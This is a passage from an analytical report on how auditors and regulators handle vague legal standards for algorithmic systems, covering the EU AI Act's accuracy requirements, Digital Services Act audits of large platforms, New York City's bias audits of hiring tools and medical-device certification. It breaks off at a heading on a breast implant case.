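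Counting harms directly makes the disagreement easier to understand. System A finds 25 more melanomas than system B but sends 891 more healthy moles for examination. A is the better system if one missed melanoma is worse than about 36 needless referrals. Doctors, patients and health officials can debate that figure without knowing what an F-score is.

The CV tool involves a similar trade-off. An employer sees the unsuitable people on a shortlist but rarely learns about good applicants the tool left out. A provider that wants satisfied customers therefore has a reason to favour precision, while applicants would probably care more about recall.

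### Fixed minimums or the provider's own justification

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect harmonised standards to leave most of these choices to providers and, in the end, to the authorities that enforce the Act. They cite the standards bodies' reluctance to settle moral questions and the lack of scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across so many uses. Later developments fit this prediction. JTC 21 has divided its trustworthiness framework into more parts, including one on human oversight listed in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) on Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of a separate project on accuracy. The abstract on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes that document as "not specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to contain a threshold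 for melanoma.

The paper goes further and concludes that prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds "cannot work". This is convincing for a single threshold across all high-risk systems, because even one piece of software can need different thresholds in different places. In a clinic where 20% of the moles are melanomas, detector A's precision would rise from 8.8% to about 70% with the same software. A minimum precision of 50% would allow the detector in that clinic but ban it from general screening.

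The argument against a uniform threshold is much weaker for a single well-defined use. A regulator could require every detector that screens the general population to find at least 90% of melanomas on a common test set. The rule that software should outperform the dermatologists it replaces is also a kind of uniform threshold, because it applies to every such product, even though the required accuracy may change as doctors improve.

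Without a common minimum for accuracy, much depends on the provider's own justification. Providers must list and justify their metrics in the technical documentation, but a weak system can have thorough documentation. For example, a detector that misses half of all melanomas could pass one of the yes/no checks in *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, which is that the system "has documented its accuracy, error rates and limits".

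Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. This would help buyers more if competing products used the same metrics. At present, the maker of A could advertise 95% recall and the maker of B 98.7% accuracy, and a hospital could not tell from those figures which product finds more cancers.

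As with human oversight, fixed requirements are easiest to justify for the metrics and the amount of evidence. For each type of use, a standard could prescribe which error rates to report and how small an error rate the test must be able to rule out for each group. Minimum accuracy levels are promising for melanoma detection, because laboratory examination can usually establish whether a mole was cancerous. In hiring, however, experienced recruiters may disagree about which applicant was better, so a minimum of 90% accuracy would only require the system to agree with whoever labelled the test data.

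Article 15(2) is a starting point, since it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

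## What did auditors do with vague terms in the Digital Services Act?

Since 2024, auditors have had to judge compliance with equally vague duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). It regulates online platforms and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. As Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, these services must "diligently" identify and assess the "systemic risks" they create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and reduce them. Their measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Under other articles, they must handle complaints in a "timely" manner and suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content.

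Article 37 also requires each service to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess its compliance. Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024, and a third round began to appear in late 2026. These audits are probably the largest test so far of how auditors handle vague terms in a law about algorithms.

### Three verdicts and a company's own benchmarks

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. For each duty, the auditor gives one of three verdicts with "reasonable" assurance, which means a high but not absolute level of confidence:

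- "Positive" means that the company complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't change the verdict.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

One negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor cannot reach a verdict with enough confidence, the report has to explain why.

Before the audit starts, the company must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Each benchmark is the company's own definition of a vague legal term, such as how many hours count as "timely". The auditor defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" these benchmarks and other information from the company, and sets a materiality threshold, the amount of deviation that would change the verdict.

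When auditors test each company against its own benchmark, the verdicts can be hard to compare. Suppose platform A defines "timely" as 72 hours and platform B defines it as 14 days, and each receives 1,000 complaints. A answers 900 within 72 hours and the other 100 on day five, while B answers all of them on day ten. An auditor who tolerates 5% late answers would fail A and pass B, although A answered every complaint sooner than B did.

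### What the first auditors used as criteria

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG produced 17 of the first 19 reports. EY's report on Facebook uses the text of the law as the audit criterion and adds "management's definition" where one was available. Holznagel, who read most of the reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, had expected the auditors to explain in their own words what each duty requires. The first reports followed ISAE 3000, and its presumption in favour of criteria prescribed by law may partly explain why legal text was copied.

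Facebook's management defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven infringements in a year, after which Facebook blocks the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel finds this surprisingly lenient. Facebook had no definition for a similar term in the article on trusted flaggers (organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise).

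EY, which audited Facebook, agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on legal interpretation. EY's report also makes Meta responsible for "defining ambiguous terms". Holznagel found no instance in the audit where EY interpreted the law itself or explained why one of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

The same words meant different things at different companies. The Act requires platforms to let users change how content is recommended through an option that is "directly and easily accessible". *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared the companies' definitions of this phrase. Facebook required intuitive, reliable and easy-to-find entry points, Snapchat required tools available to all users, and Pinterest required an initial pop-up and access with one click. TikTok redacted its definition. A setting three menus deep could therefore meet Snapchat's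 definition but not Pinterest's, even though EY audited both companies.

A definition can also replace one vague phrase with another. Snapchat defined "unambiguous" as "leaving no room for multiple interpretations", which doesn't specify how large or visible a label has to be.

An auditor that does not interpret a vague term for itself can miss a problem. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer an option for recommendations that do not rely on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that when users chose this option on Facebook and Instagram, the choice did not persist. That looks like a breach if the law requires an effective choice, but there is nothing to report if the option only has to exist. Holznagel notes that EY did not mention the problem.

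FTI Consulting, which audited X, did more of the work itself. It applied readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were "plain" and "intelligible", and disclosed the benchmark it used, so readers of the report can see the criterion and object to it. A readability score is an imperfect measure of whether people understand a text. FTI also found more failures than the other auditors, but X may have complied less, as Holznagel acknowledges, so the difference doesn't show how much stricter FTI was.

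### One duty, eight audits

Article 26(2) requires platforms to let users declare that a post is commercial, and to show that declaration to others. In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared how auditors assessed this duty at eight social media platforms. All eight passed, although the auditors had checked very different things.

The only procedure common to all eight audits was asking management or responsible staff about the platform's approach. Five reports described checking whether the label was visible, and only two described checking its translation into EU languages. Only Deloitte reported a sample size, and its sample for LinkedIn was a single video showing how to reach the labelling tool. X had no such tool and relied on hashtags such as #ad. None of the reports proposed a threshold for when a tool or label is good enough.

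Even a single firm, EY, varied its approach. It told YouTube to extend its tool to a mobile app that lacked it, and told Facebook to keep a central list of every place where commercial posts can appear. Annabell could not see why only Facebook received the second recommendation, since other platforms are similarly complex. Eight passes may be correct for a duty this simple, but the reports don't show how bad a tool would have to be to fail.

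*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at duties that concern algorithms. It compares the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and finds that auditors turned the same legal terms into different measures.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Could not establish that the option worked throughout the audit period |
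| Show no ads based on profiling to users who are minors with "reasonable certainty" | Reported that the system sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving a figure | Took the user's stated age as "reasonable certainty" | Not reported by Solarova and colleagues |
| Do not target ads with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Relied on the advertiser's contractual responsibility for its data | Tested that the system blocked ads with forbidden keywords |

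Meta removed all ads for users it identified as minors, which is a strong measure for children who give their real age. But a 14-year-old who claims to be 30 counts as an adult under Meta's definition. An auditor who thought "reasonable certainty" required the platform to use other signs of age could have reached a different conclusion about the same system.

KPMG also deserves some credit for explaining that it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok made to its recommender systems during the year. Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted such limits tended to give worse verdicts, while those who made confident claims without publishing figures tended to give positive ones. But they had only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential versions may contain the missing figures.

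The proposed tests use simulated users. To test the ban on profiling minors, researchers would create two groups of accounts that differ only in age, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. The accounts would watch videos on a topic such as gaming for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the researchers would count the ads that match each account's interests. If minors do not see significantly fewer matching ads than adults, the researchers would conclude that the platform profiles minors.

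This is a real test, but its decision rule has two flaws. The result depends on the sample size, as with the goodness-of-fit test for representative data. If 40% of adults' ads and 30% of minors' ads match their interests, the platform fails with 100 ads in each group but passes with 1,000. The rule also lacks a baseline. If 10% of ads would match by chance, a rate of 30% suggests that minors are still getting targeted ads. A better test would compare minors with accounts that have shown no interests, and would set in advance how large a difference is acceptable.

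### Who should define the terms?

Judging by EY's contract and report, audit firms hold that interpreting the law is not the auditor's job. EY wrote that many of Facebook's duties "needed to be supplemented" by the company's own legal determinations, benchmarks or definitions. There are respectable reasons for this position. Courts decide what a law means, and a company can plan better if it knows in advance what an auditor will measure. If each firm used its own definitions, the verdict could also depend on which firm a platform had hired. In its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), KPMG attributes the many comments on the risk duties to the broad and subjective interpretation of those duties, and sees a need for further guidance.

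Holznagel answers that Article 37 tells auditors to assess compliance with the DSA. An auditor who accepts a company's definitions without question assesses compliance with the company's reading of the DSA, which could be wrong. He thinks the reference to company benchmarks can only mean that auditors should use compatible metrics. If Facebook records response times in hours, for example, the auditor would also measure in hours, but would decide independently how many hours are acceptable.

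He accepts that this would make audits more subjective, with auditors disagreeing as lower courts do, and sees that as an advantage. Companies, auditors, regulators and others would each propose what diligence requires until they agreed. But lower courts have appeal courts to settle their disagreements. Auditors' interpretations would converge only if the Commission or the Court of Justice corrected the bad ones, which takes years, or if auditors read and responded to each other's reports.

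Both sides can cite the European Commission's rules. Under Article 10(2)(a), the auditor defines the criteria based on what the company supplies. Under recital 16, the verdict should be "positive with comments" if the company complies "according to the benchmarks" it reported but the auditor has remarks about those benchmarks. On a literal reading, an auditor who considers a 72-hour benchmark far too slow can say so only in a comment.

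However, recitals explain a law's articles but cannot override them. A delegated regulation also cannot change the law it supplements. Article 8 allows either kind of positive verdict only if the company "has complied with an audited obligation", and the obligation comes from the DSA. The auditor should therefore give a negative verdict if a company meets its own benchmark but breaches the DSA.

The text most clearly requires interpretation where the duties are broadest. Article 14 requires auditors to analyse whether a platform's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing how the platform dealt with the risks before and after it introduced the measures. For the protection of minors, recital 24 says auditors should understand what counts as an appropriate measure on the particular service. Auditors must decide what these words mean to do either, so a contract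 that excludes legal interpretation is hard to reconcile with the job. Holznagel concedes that most of the detailed rules on auditing risk concern how a company made its assessment, which could encourage auditors to check only the procedure.

His reading fits the articles better, but the drafting gives the firms a plausible excuse. An auditor who is unsure could report results under more than one definition. For example (the figures are invented), the auditor might report that Facebook answered 96% of complaints within its own 72-hour standard but only 61% within 24 hours, and explain which definition the auditor considers correct. The Commission could then see how much the verdict depends on the definition.

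### Duties that auditors did not judge

EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions when it audited Facebook, and KPMG reached none on six when it audited TikTok. In both audits, these included the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and the general duty to protect minors.

Both firms' reason was that the Commission was investigating the platforms and might hold important evidence that the auditors had not seen. Albert writes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms, recommends withholding a conclusion in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

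The rules let an auditor withhold a verdict when the evidence is too weak, but an investigation doesn't weaken the auditor's own evidence. EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully with its requests about the investigation. Under Article 10, an auditor with reasonable doubts about a company's information should adapt its methods to get the evidence it needs. Reports and guidance from regulators can raise such doubts. Holznagel argues that the opening of an investigation should also count as grounds for doubt, which would make it a reason for more testing.

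FTI judged whether X had met its risk duties even though the Commission was investigating the same question. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative verdicts on these duties, and it criticised X for failing to assess how its recommender systems, moderation and advertising affected the risks. X leaves some borderline posts up but limits their reach. It had treated this policy purely as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to examine whether the policy might also create risks.

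The other auditors of risk duties mostly checked procedures. A platform must assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do these assessments. In these three recommendations, the auditors did not say that any particular feature should have been assessed. To say that, they would have had to decide what "critical" means.

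X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on its risk duties, citing the investigation, uncertainty about what the duties cover, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no verdict on duties under investigation. Changing auditors is legal and can protect independence, but here it meant that the negative verdicts on X's risk duties disappeared without any finding that X had improved.

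### The second and third rounds

Audit results looked better in the second round, according to KPMG, itself a DSA auditor. It compared 23 reports from 2025 with the first 19. The share of positive verdicts on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, while "positive with comments" fell from 17% to 15% and negative verdicts from 11% to 6%.

These shares add up to 100% in each year, so they leave out duties without a verdict. When a duty moves from "negative" to no verdict, as X's risk duties did, the share of positive verdicts goes up even if the platform has changed nothing. The second round also included four services that had not been audited before. Platforms may well have improved, but the percentages alone do not show by how much.

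Auditors most often failed platforms on Article 16(5), with negative verdicts in 43% of reports. It requires platforms to notify people promptly of decisions about content they reported and to tell them how to challenge those decisions. The timing requirement is vague, but an auditor can easily see whether a notice explains how to appeal. On the much vaguer risk duties, auditors gave many "positive with comments" verdicts. They may find it easier to fail a company when they can point to something specific that is missing.

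Auditors also reached different overall opinions from similar results. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, although it had given no negative verdict on any duty. For the same reason, EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion. Under Article 8, a negative overall opinion requires at least one negative verdict, so EY's decision fits the rules better than BDO's.

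By the third round, auditors had more guidance on at least one vague duty, protecting minors, because the Commission had published guidelines on it in July 2025. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compared their measures with those guidelines. Pornhub still refused to check every user's age, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. FTI, its auditor, rejected that reasoning and gave Pornhub a negative verdict on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

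An auditor can therefore reject a client's interpretation and publish the result. FTI did this in the first of the two verdicts, before the Commission's guidelines could have had much effect, so guidance is probably helpful but not necessary. Guidance also answers part of the firms' objection, because an auditor who relies on the guidelines isn't inventing the law.

Auditors will soon have to apply the DSA's vague terms to a chatbot. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that it must comply by the end of December. Under the delegated regulation, the first audit period begins four months after designation and the auditor has a year from then to finish the report, so ChatGPT's first audit is due by about the end of 2027. Auditors of applications built on large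 language models are to examine the company's controls first and then choose tests according to how robust those controls are.

### Did the Commission agree with the auditors?

A Commission decision against a platform should offer a check on the auditor's verdict, but in practice there has been very little to compare.

| Service | What the Commission did | What the auditor concluded on related duties |
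|---|---|---|
| X | Fined it €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties | BDO gave no verdict on duties under investigation (2025) |
| AliExpress | Fined it €550 million in July 2026 over counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products | KPMG gave no verdict on the main risk duties (2024) |
| Temu | Fined it €200 million over illegal products | Temu had published no audit report by December 2025 |
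| Facebook and Instagram | Made Meta's commitments on reporting content and handling complaints binding in November 2026 | EY gave no verdict on several of these duties for Facebook (2024) |

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission's preliminary findings of July 2024 covered deceptive design, transparency about advertising, and researchers' access to data. The Commission had therefore already explained its concerns when BDO's audit period began in August 2024. FTI's negative verdicts on X's risk duties would make a more interesting comparison, but the Commission was still investigating those duties in December 2025.

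The fine against AliExpress is the DSA's largest so far, as Stan (2026) reports in *AliExpress fine*. The sale of dangerous products is the sort of risk an auditor is supposed to examine, and a negative verdict in 2024 could have warned the public well before the Commission finished its case. A positive one would also have been informative, because the fine would then have been a reason to doubt the auditor's methods.

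Temu's case gives some indication of what the Commission considers adequate. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* concerns the duty to have "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against illegal products. After the fine, the Commission accepted a plan under which Temu will use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures reduce the risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). A written policy would not be enough to show such a reduction. Auditors are already supposed to make a similar before-and-after comparison under Article 14.

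Meta's case ended with commitments instead of a finding of breach. A company can avoid a fine by offering commitments before the final decision, and the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (2026) gives Meta four months to carry them out. The commitments concern easy access to the tools for reporting content and making complaints, which Articles 16(1) and 20(3) require. EY had reached no conclusion on either article. After the first audit, Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the audit's conclusions showed full compliance and that none was adverse, but the lack of adverse conclusions doesn't show that Meta met the duties on which EY reached no conclusion.

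Comparisons between auditors' verdicts and the Commission's findings are lacking because the Commission decides cases that it has investigated, and most of the large audit firms withhold a verdict once an investigation is open. The best remaining evidence would come from verdicts that auditors gave before an investigation began. If auditors also had to judge compliance with duties under investigation, the Commission could check those verdicts against its own findings a year or two later and learn which audit methods had missed a breach.

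## What happened when New York fixed the measure in advance?

Under the DSA, auditors often tested companies against definitions the companies had written themselves. But for hiring software, New York City prescribed a calculation that every auditor has to make, rather than requiring tools to be "free of bias" and leaving auditors to interpret the phrase.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote detailed rules and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated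 Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page.

### One formula and no pass mark

If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In both cases

impact ratio = the group's rate / the rate of the group with the highest rate.

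The auditor does this for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race, so one audit can have up to 23 ratios.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

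Under guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses, US federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate. The EEOC calls this four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer may be able to justify a ratio below 0.8, and may still have discriminated even if its ratio is higher.

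New York adopted the ratio but set no minimum. Under Local Law 144, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 may keep using it as long as it publishes the figure. Employers can be fined up to $1,500 for each day they use a tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices, which can add up to over half a million dollars a year. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a low published ratio could help an applicant who sues, and this gives employers with bad results a reason not to publish them.

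The formula also uses the median score as its cut-off, but employers might use a different one. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, who are 16 men and 4 women, the women's selection rate is a quarter of the men's. Gerchick and colleagues consider the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

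### Twenty applicants of unknown sex

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios and reports how many there were. In the example above, suppose another 20 people of unknown sex applied and the tool rejected all of them. The published ratio for women would still be 0.8, but the true one could be quite different.

| The 20 rejected applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
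|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| All women | 50% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Ten women and ten men | 45% | 36% | 0.80 |
| All men | 42% | 40% | 0.96 |

Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation with real audits. They collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and in several audits, applicants with missing data outnumbered those with complete data. Where an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, the researchers calculated how low each group's impact ratio could be if all of those applicants belonged to that group. Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

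That is a worst case, which Gerchick and colleagues say is unlikely to hold. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share falls to 28%. Both figures measure how often an auditor who knew the missing details might have reported a ratio on the other side of 0.8, not how many tools are biased.

Small groups make the ratio unstable even when no data are missing. In one of the city's worked examples, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary justifies the omission and still gives the group's size and rate. This avoids publishing nearly meaningless ratios, but it often leaves the smallest minorities without one.

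A small group can also distort everyone else's result, because each group's rate is compared with the highest group's rate. Another of the city's examples includes four Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had too, their rate would have risen from 75% to 100%, and every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter. The four make up 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor could not have excluded them.

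### Which data to use

The law's formula doesn't specify which applicants to count. Auditors must normally use historical data from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on "test data" if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but the rules don't define "statistically significant". In the example with 100 men and 100 women, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.8 runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. One auditor might accept this sample because it meets a common minimum size, while another might reject it because the interval is consistent with both equal treatment and a large disparity.

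Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. They could not tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data had little to do with real applicants. One audit filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator. With enough invented applicants, that produces ratios close to 1 however biased the tool is.

Historical data can mislead too, because auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a large employer receives applications from 900 men and 900 women and selects 450 of each. A small employer receives 100 of each but sets a different cut-off score, and selects 50 men and 20 women. The small employer's own ratio is 0.4, but the pooled ratio is 0.94, and both employers may publish the pooled figure. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its data to the pool, but Gerchick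 and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on.

*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023, in which auditors described similar freedom. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Others reported that auditors guess applicants' sex and race from their names, although the city prohibits this. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the US population is. The interviews show what auditors could do and had seen, but not how common these practices were.

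Auditors also interpreted the formula in different ways. Each group's rate is divided by the highest rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one that did. This happened mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, an auditor who ignores the four Pacific Islander men when choosing the highest rate may calculate a ratio above 1 for them.

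### Who counts as independent

An auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not require a licence or specific training. Groves and colleagues' interviewees included people with backgrounds in statistics, software, human resources and law, and they disagreed about what an auditor may do. Some also advised clients on how to fix problems. Others thought an auditor who gives such advice is no longer independent, and two pointed out that US law bars the auditors of company accounts from selling certain other services to the same client.

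Some companies did early audits in-house, reasoning that another department counted as independent. This reading is hard to defend because the rules exclude anyone employed by an employer that wants to use the tool. But employers did not have to submit their audits to the agency, so nobody checked the auditor's independence before the employer started using the tool.

There is a practical argument for auditors working more closely with clients. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that working with clients to improve their data made a better audit possible. Getting data was often the hardest part, because the law applies only to employers, while vendors hold much of the data. An auditor who keeps a strict distance may get only the data the vendor chooses to provide.

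### Which tools count

The most important discretion came before any audit began, in deciding whether the law covered a tool. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the agency's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

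An employer that weights the tool's score at 34%, and an interview and a work sample at 33% each, therefore needs an audit. An employer that weights the score and the interview at 45% each, and the work sample at 10%, does not need one, although the score counts for more in its decisions. The definition is quite precise, but it depends on how each employer uses the tool, which outsiders rarely know. Two employers could buy the same software and correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit. Groves and colleagues report that vendors lobbied for narrow definitions, while civil society groups wanted to remove the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Some of the researchers had submitted their own comments on the rules, so they were not neutral observers of that dispute.

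In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices for applicants. A missing report doesn't show that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use an automated hiring tool, or may use one that the law doesn't cover. The researchers call this ambiguity "null compliance", and they don't conclude that the roughly 95% of employers without reports broke the law. The 18 reports would mean that 90% of covered employers had posted one if the law covered only 20 of the 391, but only 6% if it covered 300.

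### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city agency enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

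These were potential violations, and no court has decided how many were real. But a few borderline cases can't explain a gap this large, and it arose under a law with a fixed formula. The state's auditors may just have checked more carefully, since the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about hiring tools during the period. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Better routing would not have solved the whole problem, because applicants usually won't know to complain about a tool if the employer never tells them it ranked them.

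The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to train staff, write procedures for handling complaints, and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. The interviews could matter most, since a website doesn't show how much weight an employer gives to a tool's score.

The agency also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech in autumn 2026. Through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the city council has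 ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May 2026 would create a city office to take complaints about AI. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published their study in 2025. Stricter enforcement would make the law a better test of what a fixed formula can achieve, because employers have so far risked little by ignoring the law.

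### What the public numbers made possible

In the law's favor, outsiders found most of these faults by using data it made public. Because auditors had to publish counts, rates and ratios for the same groups, Gerchick and colleagues could combine all 116 audits into one dataset, check the arithmetic and recalculate the results under different assumptions. The work still took hundreds of hours, because the city kept no central collection and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. Nobody could do this with the eight DSA audits of labels for commercial posts, because their auditors checked different things and published almost no measurements.

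Employers also published unflattering results. In 53% of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. But in the smaller collection that Wright and colleagues examined, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If each of 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would include at least one. A city that wanted to add a pass mark would therefore have to decide whether a single low ratio is enough to fail a tool. At present, auditors can decide. One of them declared that tools had "passed" its standards even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

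The published ratios also come only from employers that accepted the law covered them and posted their results. If employers with bad ratios were more likely to declare themselves exempt, the tools in use could have considerably worse ratios than the published ones.

Several of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said the law had helped by prompting clients to document their systems and to think about bias for the first time. One compared it to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but improves the next ones. These auditors sell related services, so they benefit if such laws spread, but they were also frank about this law's loopholes.

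Some employers stopped using AI hiring tools in response to the law, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly those employers' recruiters choose without the tools, which the law does not require anyone to measure.

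## What does product certification show about assessors' discretion?

New York's bias audits have existed only since 2023, but the AI Act borrows its conformity assessments from EU product law, which has a much longer record. Notified bodies have applied vague safety requirements to medical devices since the 1990s, and some of their failures led to court cases and reforms. Manufacturers of medium- and high-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, whereas most providers under the AI Act will assess themselves.

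### How a notified body reviews a file

The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to support their claims with "sufficient" clinical evidence. BioMed Alliance (2025), which represents European medical societies, objects that the regulation does not define "sufficient" or specify whether the evidence must come from patients or can come from laboratory and animal tests. The regulation's risk classes don't determine how much evidence is enough. A coronary stent and the introducer a doctor uses to reach the blood vessel are both in the highest class, but the introducer needs less clinical investigation before it goes on sale.

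A review starts with the manufacturer's file, in which the manufacturer explains how the device meets each general safety and performance requirement and points to the evidence. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, partly on site, and its reviewers read the file. If a reviewer doubts that the evidence supports a claim, the body sends the manufacturer a question, which stays open until the answer satisfies the reviewer. Notified bodies report two or three such requests in an average high-risk review. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) found that certifying both the quality system and the product usually takes 13 to 24 months.

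Suppose a reviewer asks the manufacturer of a melanoma detector whether its test images include enough patients with dark skin. The manufacturer could collect 500 more images, or argue from published research that the existing images are enough. It could also narrow the intended purpose to patients with lighter skin, which would resolve the question without new evidence. Another reviewer might have accepted the original submission, or rejected the narrower purpose because doctors would probably use the detector on everyone.

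Closed questions like this one would make useful precedents, but notified bodies must keep their clients' files confidential and, as independent companies, fall outside the EU's freedom of information law. BioMed Alliance points out that manufacturers have no public database showing what evidence a notified body accepted for a similar device. Notified bodies also may not advise a manufacturer on its evidence before it applies. In a survey cited by the European Commission, 71% of notified bodies said that more than half the clinical evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. The bodies tend to blame poor preparation, but manufacturers would probably prepare better if they could see what reviewers had accepted.

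### The breast implant case

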